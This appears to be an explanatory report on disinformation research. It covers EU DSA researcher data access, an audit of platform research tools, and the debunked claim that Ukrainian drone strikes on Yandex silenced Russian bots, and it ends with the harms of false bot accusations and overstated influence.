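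By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that they had still approved none in September, citing a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

Access to public data has improved more, at least on paper. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. In July 2026 it announced that X would provide free access and stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public data themselves (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to do so. The EU's board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient.

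Even researchers with access may not get the data they need. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. The auditors used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok recommended during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts through the tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 percent of the posts. A new amplifier account with a few dozen followers would probably be excluded too. Within weeks, between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts had also become inaccessible, often because they broke the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political posts.

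The tools also leave out the platforms' AI labels, so researchers can't use the tools to count the posts that a platform has marked as AI-generated.

### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

Between October 7 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Britain's Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views. According to *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* (Vivdych, 2026), Ukraine's president said there were fewer bots, and Lithuania's prime minister wanted more such strikes to protect elections.

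Most people who made the claim pointed to a chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, that showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak. But Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that this traffic comes mostly from Yandex's crawler, a program that reads web pages for the company's search engine. Engineers call a crawler a bot, and many people use the same word for a fake social media account. *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (Holnburger, 2026) blames this confusion and wishful thinking for the claim's spread. One popular version put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which had no data about the party.

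Graphika tested the claim on communities it was already tracking. On Sunday, October 11, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. That is a drop of 4 percent, and the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent during the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the claims lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking spaces.

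These figures show that the strikes did not silence a large share of the accounts. They don't rule out Russian operators, because an operator targeting Germans doesn't need to use Yandex's servers.

Two Ukrainian groups looked at pro-Russian activity directly. LetsData, which monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). CAT-UA found that pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics it tracked fell on October 8 and 11 (Vivdych, 2026, *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*). This is weak evidence of a partial effect. If each topic were independently as likely to fall as to rise on each day, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten. The topics also share a news cycle, so they probably don't move independently.

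Holnburger thinks the strikes may still have serious effects on Russia's digital infrastructure. But outsiders can't quickly measure the activity of fake accounts, because platforms reveal little about the ones they find, and requests under the DSA take too long.

### When real people get called fakes

The Yandex posts suggested that many supporters of three political movements were Russian inventions. Individuals and crowds have faced similar accusations. In April 2018, British officials described the Twitter account @Ian56789 as a Russian bot, and its owner, a British man, then appeared on Sky News. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to create a crowd at Detroit's airport, although news agencies had filmed thousands of real people there. The journalist Motasem Dalloul had to film himself in Gaza after X labelled his location incorrectly.

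All of these people could answer publicly, but a nurse with 80 followers usually can't. If a platform suspends her account because a detector wrongly flagged it, she may never learn why. False accusations also give people a reason to ignore their opponents' arguments, and they help real operators, who can point to the mistakes when someone correctly exposes them.

Overstating a weak operation's influence causes a different harm. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a claim of influence requires a baseline, a reason to connect a particular action with a particular change, and a way to track that change in an audience. Few published cases have all three. Graphika's AfD test had a good baseline, but it measured posting, not opinion. OODA Loop's *Should We Really Be Worried Over Influence Campaigns* cites Carnegie's 2021 finding that research on the effects of influence operations was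 "limited and scattered".

Without such evidence, a news story about a foreign campaign "swaying" an election can make voters doubt a legitimate result. It can also lead governments to choose the wrong remedy, as in the Lithuanian prime minister's call for more strikes. Exaggerated headlines can also help operators such as Dark Clark's, who already inflate their results, justify their budgets.
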